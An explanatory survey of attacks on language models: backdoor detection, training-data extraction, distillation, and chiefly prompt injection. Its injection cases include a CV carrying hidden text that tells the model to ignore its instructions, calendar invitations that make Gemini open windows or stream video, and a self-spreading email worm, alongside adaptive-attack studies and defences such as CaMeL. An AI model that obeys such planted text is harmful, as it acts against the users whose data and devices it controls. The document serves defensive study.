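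An outsider who only poisons data can't hide a backdoor this well. Kaneko (2026) proved this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* for attacks that work through the labels of poisoned examples. Suppose some rule decides which inputs are triggers, and training on 1,000 labelled examples produces a model that follows it. A defender who has that many examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

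The defender, however, has to start with examples of triggered inputs, and someone who doesn't suspect a backdoor has none. Kaneko's proof is about working out the rule and doesn't offer a way to discover that a model has a backdoor.

### Scanning for backdoors

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that starts without any such examples. It first gives the model the special markers that normally structure a chat, which often makes a poisoned model output fragments of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. It then picks out suspicious strings and tests each one for two signs of a trigger. The first is that the string draws the model's attention (the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input counts) almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The second is that it makes the output much more predictable. For example,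 when the trigger is present, a backdoored model asked for a poem about joy may have only one possible response instead of many.

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact string. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reported few false alarms. The scanner needs access to the weights, though, and works best when the backdoor produces one fixed response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, a response that can take many forms.

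Some backdoors are triggered by a prompt's subject and tone rather than by a specific string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor that responds to prompts showing an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. To check the idea behind the scanner's first step, the researchers let the model generate 512 texts freely. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to trigger it.

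Other methods use the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), patterns in these numbers separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion weights, but the researchers knew the triggers in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports simple detectors that did nearly as well without examples of the trigger. It warns that an attacker who knows about such a detector could train the backdoor to evade it.

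A backdoored model is similar to tampered software. In 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into an update of SolarWinds' network management program, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. SolarWinds had signed the update itself, so checking the signature didn't reveal the tampering. Likewise, a checksum can't reveal a backdoor in a model whose own developer trained it on poisoned data. Analysts could read the malicious SolarWinds code, work out what it did and tell the company what to delete, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights that way. The model's developer may have to retrain it without the poisoned documents, which requires knowing which ones they were.

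### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Microsoft's scanner depends on models memorising some of their training examples. Outsiders can also exploit this memorisation to learn about data that the developer meant to keep private.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was in the data is enough to reveal their diagnosis. The attack works because models usually do slightly better on examples they were trained on.

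Some records are easy for any model, so high confidence alone proves little. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini, who also led the work on expired domains, and other colleagues published a stronger test. The attacker trains many models, some with the record and some without it, and compares the target's confidence with both groups:

ratio = probability of this confidence if the record was used ÷ probability if it was not

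On a standard set of small photographs, this test identified 8.4% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. If an attacker checks 1,000 pictures from the training set and 1,000 others, the test flags about 84 of the first group and one of the second, so nearly every flagged picture is a training picture. But if only one in a hundred of the pictures checked was in the training set, the test flags 99 pictures wrongly for every 84 it flags correctly.

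Language models resist this attack better. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues tested several versions of it on models with up to 12 billion weights, and most versions did barely better than guessing. Developers often train such a model on each document only once or a few times, among billions of others, so most documents have little effect on the weights.

There is a defence with a mathematical guarantee, called differential privacy. The developer limits how much any one record can affect training and adds random noise. In the simplest version, a number ε sets the strength of the protection, and every possible membership test has to satisfy

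share of members caught ≤ exp(ε) × share of others wrongly flagged

With ε = 1, an attacker who accepts a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of the members, compared with 8.4% in the experiment. The noise also makes the model less accurate, and a small ε can reduce accuracy a lot.

Ordinary websites can leak the same kind of fact. If a login page shows "wrong password" for some addresses and "no such user" for others, anyone can find out who has an account. The site's owner can fix this by showing the same message in both cases. A model's developer can't fix the leak by changing one message, because the leak is a slight difference in the model's confidence across all its answers.

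### Recovering training text

An attacker can recover training text without already having a copy of it. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and others spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 different passages of its training data. They asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes output memorised text, including people's contact details.

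To confirm that the passages were memorised, the researchers compared the output with several terabytes of public web text and counted only matches of at least 50 tokens in a row. The count is probably too low because it leaves out memorised text that wasn't in their collection. Under ordinary questioning, the same model had seemed to have memorised almost nothing, because its training as an assistant had hidden the stored text without removing it.

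Extracting training text from a model is similar to stealing a database, but it gives the attacker less. A thief who copies a database gets every record, complete and in order, while someone who questions a model gets scattered passages and has little control over which ones. The model can be harder for its developer to clean up, however. A database owner can quickly delete one customer's record, but reliably removing a passage from a model means training it again without that passage. Developers therefore mostly try to prevent the problem by removing duplicates before training, since models memorise repeated text most easily. They also block outputs that match known text.

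### Copying a model through queries

The third kind of reading targets the model itself. If a linear classifier returns exact scores, an attacker can recover every weight and the constant b. The attacker first sends an all-black picture, in which every pixel value is zero, and the score is b. When one pixel value is set to 1 and the rest stay at zero, the score is b plus the weight for that value. The classifier in the earlier example has 150,528 pixel values, so the attack takes 150,529 queries.

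In 2024, Carlini and another group of colleagues recovered part of a language model, though nobody can do this to a whole one. A language model's last step multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a large table of weights to give a score for every token in its vocabulary. At most h of these lists of scores can be independent of each other, so an attacker can find h by collecting many lists and counting the independent ones. The group found that h was 1,024 for one of OpenAI's older models and 2,048 for another. For less than $20, they also recovered the last table of weights, up to a change of coordinates. OpenAI then restricted the features that had made the attack possible.

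Most copying is less exact. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its model Claude. In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reported that the alleged distillation was meant to improve Alibaba's Qwen models.

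| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities reportedly targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |
| Alibaba | About 28.8 million | Advanced capabilities in general |

The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June through about 25,000 accounts, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy customer might have. Anthropic detects such campaigns by looking across accounts for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and tens of thousands of near-identical prompts. Banning one account achieves little, because the services that resell access replace it with another.

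The accusations come from Anthropic, the injured party, which used its February report to argue for export controls on chips. But some of its evidence is specific. Anthropic says that technical data from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic gives no measurement of how much the copied answers improved the other companies' models. The legal position is less clear than the word "theft" suggests, and Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026) reports that by September the US government was accusing Chinese firms of "aggressively" copying leading models.

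Some companies try to make their models harder to copy by hiding the notes a model writes while it works through a problem, because a rival can learn more from these notes than from the final answer. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that set out to extract such notes. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to get at the hidden reasoning, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

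An intruder who steals the file of weights by ordinary hacking gets the exact model, while someone who trains another model on its answers gets an imitation that may be worse. The imitation can still help with other attacks. For example, an attacker can use it in place of the original to compute altered pictures. A company that sells the model's answers can restrict access to the file, but it still has to give customers the answers.

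## Text that a language model takes as an instruction

Prompt injection works on a trained model as soon as the model reads the attacker's text, and the attacker needs no access to the weights. To poison a model, an attacker has to wait for its developer to collect the planted text and train on it.

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application, for instance to tell a shop's chatbot to forget the shop's instructions and promise a refund. In an indirect one, the attacker puts the text in a web page, email or file and waits for somebody else's model to read it, which may happen when that person only asks for a summary.

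Jailbreaking uses tricks similar to those of prompt injection, but for a different purpose. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intentions the attacker defeats. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to break its developer's rules, usually to obtain harmful information. In a prompt injection, an attacker makes a system act against its user's wishes, for example by sending the user's private files to a stranger. Direct injection doesn't fit this division neatly, because the attacker is the user and the victim is the company that runs the application.

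### A job application with hidden text

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a program that checks CVs for a recruiter. David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the article in December 2025. With some details filled in, the attack goes like this:

1. The developer writes an instruction, such as "Score from 1 to 10 how well this CV meets our requirements."
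2. An applicant adds a line to the CV in white letters on a white background, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A recruiter who opens the file sees nothing unusual.
3. The program extracts the text of the CV. This keeps the words but discards their colour, so the hidden line now looks like every other line.
4. The program puts the developer's instruction in front of the CV and converts everything into tokens. If the instruction takes 15 tokens and the CV takes 800, the model receives a single list of 815.
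5. The model uses the whole list to compute a probability for each token that could come next:

P(next token | t₁, t₂, …, t₈₁₅)

The model processes all 815 tokens in the same way. In this simple version, no separate input marks the first 15 as instructions and the other 800 as material to judge. The model can usually tell them apart from the wording alone, because most CVs don't contain instructions. This CV does, and the model may follow them because training has made it good at following instructions.

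### How earlier systems separated commands from content

Telephone engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. American long-distance lines once carried the network's control signals on the same circuit as callers' voices, and a 2,600-hertz tone signalled that a line was idle. In the 1960s and 1970s, people made free calls by playing that tone into the handset and then dialling with further tones. Telephone companies stopped this by moving the control signals to a separate circuit that callers couldn't reach.

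The buffer overflow in the Morris worm was a similar failure, since a machine ran part of a request as if it were a program. Processors later gained a way to mark areas of memory as data and refuse to run anything stored there. This helped, but attackers learned to string together pieces of code that the program already contained. (Macro viruses also relied on documents that could contain commands, but there the makers had mixed the two on purpose.)

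SQL injection has a more complete remedy. SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose the recruiter's website has a search box for applicants' names, and the programmer builds each query by pasting in whatever the visitor types. For a visitor who types Lee, the database receives

SELECT record FROM applicants WHERE name = 'Lee'

The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. A visitor who types a quotation mark can therefore end the name early, and the database will read the rest as part of the command:

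SELECT record FROM applicants WHERE name = 'Lee' OR 'a' = 'a'

The added condition is true for every applicant, so the visitor gets all the records. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the name separately:

1. The program sends the command with a gap in it: SELECT record FROM applicants WHERE name = ?
2. The database analyses the command and fixes its structure, which is one comparison with one value.
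3. The program sends the visitor's text as the value for the gap.
4. The database looks for an applicant whose name is exactly that text, quotation marks included. It finds nobody.

The database finishes interpreting the command before it uses the visitor's text, so the text can't change what the command does. This works however cleverly the attacker writes, because the database doesn't have to recognise an attack. But the method only helps where programmers use it. In 2023 criminals used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations.

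### The NCSC's argument

David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests prompt injection has a similar remedy. A database handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can specify which is which. A language model only predicts the next token, and has no equivalent of the placeholder in a parameterised query. Developers can train a model to prefer genuine instructions, mark outside text as data or scan it for attacks. But these measures add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

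David C would rather treat the model as a confused deputy, a component that has privileges and can be tricked into using them for someone who doesn't. In 1988 Norm Hardy described the case that gave the problem its name. A compiler had permission to write in the folder that held a computer's billing records. A user told it to save some output under the name of the billing file, and it overwrote the bills. The compiler could have avoided this by using the user's permissions for any file the user named. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no comparable fix exists for them, and advises against using one where the remaining risk would be unacceptable.

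The description of how models work is sound, but the prediction doesn't strictly follow from it and has to be judged on evidence. Almost everything a language model does comes from its training rather than its construction, so training might also teach it to keep instructions and data apart.

### Training models to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compares language models to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, where a program may do anything. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different privileges, and the paper proposes training models to follow the more privileged instruction whenever two conflict. The developer's instructions rank above the user's, which rank above anything in a web page or file.

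Programs now usually use special marker tokens to label the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the results from tools, so that the model can treat each piece of text according to its source. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that companies train models to act on these labels, and that ordinary training data reinforces this behaviour, because in recorded conversations the model nearly always follows text labelled as the developer's. This gives attackers a reason to forge the labels. An attack called ChatInject, for example, makes a tool's output look as if it had a more privileged label. The same problem can arise without forgery if a program puts the wrong label on a stranger's text.

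*Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) compares ways of marking rank that go further than labels in the text. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers. One method adds a different set of numbers to that list for each rank, and the paper's proposed method also adds a rank signal at later stages of the computation. An attacker who controls only the text can't forge these signals. This is the nearest equivalent to a parameterised query inside a model, but it's much weaker because the model only learns to give low-ranking text less influence, whereas a parameterised query prevents the database from running a value as a command.

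Training has nevertheless made many known attacks ineffective. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) examined two attack programs that learn from their own successes. Neither succeeded against the most capable commercial models, so they had nothing to learn from. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score too well on the commonly used tests for the tests to be informative. OpenAI therefore trained an attacking model, also called GPT-Red, through self-play, and uses it to find weaknesses before release.

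Willison (2026), the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, discussed an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 that had withstood about 6,000 injection attempts by the public. Willison still advised against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. The 6,000 failures would suggest a success rate below about 1 in 2,000 only if all attempts were equally good, and attempts differ greatly in quality.

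Indirect attacks remain harder to resist than direct ones. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The failure rate was almost 300 times as high for indirect attacks, although the two tests may not be equally difficult.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

These results mostly come from attacks that predate the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections by designing a new attack for each. The original papers on most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

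All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, measures how close each comes to the goal, keeps the best and uses them to propose new ones. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods compute which changes to the text would help, much as an attacker does for pixels. They worked less reliably on text because changing one word can have large and unpredictable effects.
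- In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes the attacks, and training adjusts its weights to favour the ones that work.
- In a search, a language model rewrites the most successful texts, and the program repeats this over many generations.
- People compete to break the defence. More than 500 took part in an online competition.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, add text to the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as managing email while reading text that may contain injections. The benchmark's own attacks succeeded as little as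 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. The human competitors found 265 working attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

One successful text presented the attacker's task as steps that company policy required before the agent could do what the user wanted. This shows why repeating the user's request didn't help, since the agent could carry out the attack while still trying to fulfill that request.

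Nasr and colleagues allowed the attacker a lot of computing power and, in some tests, access to the model's internal calculations. They tested whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take, and they warn against comparing the rates for different defences. The study is therefore strong evidence against claims of near-perfect protection, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

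### Success rates in 2026

Newer models do better, but the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks has remained. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), from October, tested seven agents that use a web browser on 1,024 tasks. It first tried a fixed injection in each task, then let an attacker revise the text in response to the agent, for up to 64 attempts in all. These are the results for four of the agents:

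| Model | Fixed injection | Adapted injection | Adapted, to change the answer | Adapted, to cause an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |

GPT-5.5 did best against the fixed injections, but the adapted ones succeeded against it more than twice as often as against Sonnet 5. A test with fixed attacks can therefore rank models in the wrong order. The hidden line in the CV only has to change what the agent tells its user, which attackers found much easier than making an agent alter something in an application.

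Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports tests of the model against several attackers. The mildest test was a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, with 1,804 fixed attacks written by people for public competitions. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The 15-attempt rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most others.

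Even these figures depend on when the test was run. The Decoder earlier reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic's September figure for the same model was 4.8%. The September results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Anthropic had also changed which safeguards were active.

Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for an older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would be 99%. Evidently some tasks are much harder to attack than others, so a single average is a poor guide to the risk in any one use.

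Anthropic's harder tests used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the same 40 coding tasks used in the tests. Shade got 200 attempts at each task. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. In this table, "probes" are an extra safeguard that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Every model in the table could reason before answering.

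| Model | Earlier attacker, share of attempts | Stronger attacker, share of attempts | Tasks broken by stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% |

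The rate for Opus 5 went from under 3% to over 90% because the attacker improved. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive, and real attackers do rarely know the exact task or get 200 tries at it without anyone noticing. But the attacker broke nearly every task, which suggests that training hasn't solved the problem.

The result for Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place when a filter judged that a request might involve hacking. This happened with about 64% of requests in the stronger test. All the successful attacks came from those requests, and none from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the filter may have diverted the most aggressive attacks and left Fable 5.1 with the easier ones.

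Attacks succeeded much less often in other tasks. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts. In a browser, professional attackers' texts succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts without safeguards and in none when Anthropic turned on both the probes and a filter that blocks dangerous actions. The attackers had written those texts against an older model, so the test is weaker evidence of how well attacks adapted to the new one would work. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported in May that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded at a rate of 31.5% without safeguards in a similar browser test.

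Small models that anyone can download are far more vulnerable. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026) put injections into technical documents and measured average success rates of 89.7% against Qwen2.5-7B, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o are years old, so the differences reflect age as well as size. Sonnet 5 never followed a plain order to override its instructions and rarely leaked data, so some other kinds of injection must have worked more than 10.7% of the time.

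The measured success rate also depends on how researchers judge the outcome of an attack. *INFUSE* (2026) reports a rate of 19.6% when a language model was the judge and 15.4% when a fixed set of checks was used.

More capable models may also make better attackers. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), also from November, used a group of agents that share notes as they search for injections. The swarm still found working attacks on leading models, while Siren, the only adaptive attacker that other researchers can freely reproduce, rarely succeeded even against the previous generation. The swarm worked best when its members were highly capable models. If that pattern holds, progress in AI will strengthen both attacks and defences, and a defence that passes today's tests will need retesting against each new generation of attackers.

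### Limiting what an injection can do

David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on the model's judgement and that limit what the system can do after an injection succeeds. The best-known such design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025.

Suppose the recruiter asks an assistant to find Jane Park's CV in the inbox and email a short summary to the head of the department. With CaMeL, the assistant would work as follows:

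1. A first language model, called the privileged model, sees the recruiter's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the message, summarises the CV, looks up the department head's address and sends the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time and calls the tools.
3. To get the summary, the interpreter passes the CV to a second model, called the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value for the program to use.
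4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may see it. A value computed from several others inherits all their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against rules written in advance, for example that an address for outgoing mail must come from the recruiter or the company directory. If a call breaks a rule, the interpreter stops it or asks the recruiter.

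An attacker might hide a line in the CV that tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The quarantined model may well treat that line as an instruction, but it can't add a step to a program that already exists. If the recruiter had asked the assistant to reply to whatever address the CV gives, though, the attacker could choose the recipient without changing the program. The address would carry a label showing that it came from the CV, so the interpreter could refuse to send confidential material there.

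In tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, while the same kind of unprotected agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive. It can't handle some requests. If the recruiter says "do whatever this email asks", the privileged model can't write the program, because it isn't allowed to read the email. Someone also has to write the rules, and users who are asked for approval too often will start to give it without looking.

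CaMeL's guarantee covers the assistant's actions, not the truth of what it says. The applicant who hides a line asking for approval can still get a glowing summary or a score of 10 from the quarantined model, and the program will pass it on. So CaMeL doesn't solve the case David C uses to introduce the problem. Information can also leak indirectly. For example, if the program contacts a website once for each item in a private list, the website's owner can count the visits to learn how many items there are.

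*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes several designs based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. In the simplest, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. In another, a separate model call handles each document and returns an answer in a restricted form, so text in one applicant's CV can raise that applicant's score but can't lower anyone else's. According to the paper, general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer meaningful guarantees, so its designs limit what an agent can do.

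David C cites a shorter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools that the stranger is allowed to use. This rule is hard to adopt because people want assistants that can read a stranger's message and act on it.

Another tool, Progent, checks an agent's tool calls against rules kept outside the model. Its developers attacked it with methods designed to defeat it and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). They targeted the step in which a language model updates the rules, because that model can also be exposed to injected instructions. The paper also notes that an attack can succeed only if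 the agent can carry out the attacker's task, so a weak agent may look more secure than it is.

### Injected text on the live web

Google looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. Its researchers searched for known phrases, then used the Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms, according to SecurityWeek. False alarms were very common because security articles and research papers on prompt injection quote the same phrases.

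Most of what remained was fairly harmless. Some site owners were playing pranks, some wanted to keep AI agents away, and others hoped to improve how AI systems ranked or described their sites. A smaller group was malicious. Several pages contained commands to delete every file on the visitor's machine, though Google thought these were unlikely to work. It mostly found individuals experimenting without the advanced methods in recent research papers.

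The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports this growth alongside a study by the security company Forcepoint. Page authors shrink the text to a single pixel, make it almost transparent, or put it in comments and page descriptions that browsers don't display. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several unrelated sites, which suggests that some people are sharing tools.

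A rise of 32% is hard to interpret without knowing how many pages it started from. The search would also miss injections with new wording, the kind adaptive attackers produce. Google left social media for a separate study, and Common Crawl doesn't contain private email or shared documents, where an attacker would put text meant for one company's assistant.

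## Assistants and agents that control accounts and devices

An assistant that reads private mail and shared files can often act on them too. Mail programs, calendars and smart lights used to be separate products, and text sent to one seldom affected the others. An assistant connects them because the same language model reads from each and can call tools in each.

### Counting sources and actions

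Suppose a household uses a mail program, a calendar and a web browser. A stranger can get text into them through a message, an invitation or a web page. While the programs are separate, each source leads to about one action, which makes three source-action pairs: a message can set off an automatic reply, an invitation can add a calendar entry, and a page can start a download.

The household then installs an assistant that reads all three sources and can do five things: send mail, change the calendar, open web addresses, start video calls and operate devices in the home. If the model follows an injected instruction, text from any source can lead to any action:

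pairs = sources × actions = 3 × 5 = 15

| Set-up | Pairs without approval | Pairs that need the user's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate programs | 3 | 0 |
| Assistant with five actions | 15 | 0 |
| Same assistant, home devices removed | 12 | 0 |
| Five actions, approval for video calls and home devices | 9 | 6 |
| Five actions, assistant also reads shared documents | 20 | 0 |

The number of source-action pairs is the number of sources multiplied by the number of actions, so it grows faster than the number of features.

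The count treats switching on a lamp the same as opening a window, so a careful owner would weight the pairs by the damage they allow. It also misses attacks that need several abilities at once. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) cites Willison's three conditions for data theft: the assistant reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can communicate externally. Removing every way to send data out would prevent data theft, even if most of the 15 pairs remained.

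Asking for approval helps only if the user sometimes refuses. If the assistant asks 20 times a day and one request in 5,000 comes from an attacker, the user will see a malicious request about once every eight months, after thousands of harmless ones. The approval box may also name the action without showing which text led to it, and a user who refuses has to do the job by hand. If the user approves 90% of malicious requests, the six pairs that need approval count as 5.4, so the total falls only from 15 to 14.4.

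Users may not be safe even if they check everything an assistant writes. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes an email assistant that only writes drafts, which the user can edit or discard. A malicious sender can still use it to extract sensitive information from the user's mailbox.

### An invitation that opens the windows

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants through ordinary calendar invitations and emails. In these assistants, a central model plans each task and hands parts of it to specialised agents for the calendar, mail, home devices and phone apps. Google did not let these agents start one another, and it kept each agent's working text private. But the agents still passed their results to the central model, and the attack used that connection:

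1. The attacker sends the victim a meeting invitation with an instruction in its title. Depending on the victim's settings, the calendar may add the meeting automatically.
2. The victim asks Gemini about the week's events. The calendar agent returns the titles, so the instruction reaches the central model.
3. The instruction tells the model to wait until the user says "thanks".
4. The victim thanks Gemini, and the central model has the home agent open the windows.

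The delay matters because some assistants do not change their plans while processing outside text, and that step is over by the time the victim says thanks.

Other invitations made the assistant turn on the boiler or the lights. On Android phones, one made it open a link to the attacker's Zoom meeting, and the phone began streaming video of the victim. Another attack used two invitations. The first made the assistant put the titles of six meetings into a web address, and the second made it open that address, which sent the titles to a server that logged every request. The attacker needed the victim's email address but no special equipment or knowledge of how Gemini worked.

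The researchers rated 14 scenarios with a method adapted from car security. They demonstrated 12 of them; another researcher had already shown one, and the worm was only a proposal. Impact is the worst of four kinds of harm (financial, operational, safety and privacy). Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and what the victim has to do. For most scenarios it comes to

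(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5

which counts as "very likely" because it is above 2.4. This measures how easy an attack is, not how often anyone carries it out.

| Scenario | Risk at first | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Offensive messages, turning on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user | High | Low |
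| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| False information through saved memory | Low | Very low |

The last column is an estimate for defences that the researchers proposed but did not test. They assumed that an attacker would then need doctoral-level skill, a cluster of graphics processors and months of work. This assumption looks optimistic for defences that try to recognise malicious text, since competitors in Nasr and colleagues' study found hundreds of ways past such measures. It is more plausible for fixed rules, such as one that stops the assistant from launching an app after it has read outside text. Nassi and colleagues gave no credit for a countdown with a cancel button, because it relies on the user to stop the attack.

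The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to fix them. In a reply dated June, Google listed confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and a classifier that filters out injected instructions. It said these measures had reached all users before the researchers published. Google tested the fixes by repeating the original attacks and many variations, but gave no success rates. It also called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed attacks on their own accounts.

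### A worm made of text

The calendar attack reaches only people the attacker sends something to. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) designed an email that makes assistants pass it on, and named it Morris-II after the 1988 Morris worm.

It targets assistants that store a user's mail and fetch the most similar messages whenever they write something new, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The email contains a jailbreak, an order to copy the whole passage into the answer, and a task such as listing private details from other messages. It spreads as follows:

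1. The email arrives, and the assistant stores it automatically.
2. The user later asks for a reply to somebody else. The assistant fetches some old messages to help with the reply, including the attacker's.
3. The model writes a normal reply, then adds the copied passage and the private details.
4. The reply goes out, and the recipient's assistant stores it in turn.

Cohen and colleagues tested this in a mail program of their own, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model and 2,000 real emails from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. The attack works only if three things happen:

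success rate = rate of retrieval × rate of copying × rate of leaking data

When the assistant fetched 20 messages at a time, the worm caused about one new infection for every five emails (20%), both for replies and for drafts that the user had asked the assistant to expand. The worm spread less often through emails that the assistant wrote from a subject line alone.

The figure assumes that every recipient has a vulnerable assistant. If only one in ten does, an infected assistant has to send about 50 emails to infect another, and the worm dies out if users clean up their mailboxes before it sends that many. The attackers' email began with a paragraph about Enron, which made it resemble the other mail in the mailbox. When the assistant fetched 70% of the mailbox, this version was among the messages it fetched 77.1% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a version that began with friendly greetings.

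Cohen and colleagues also passed the worm along chains of 20 assistants, where every assistant was certain to retrieve it. The worm copied itself and leaked data more than 90% of the time for the first 11 steps. By the twentieth step, the rate was between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other messages the assistant fetched.

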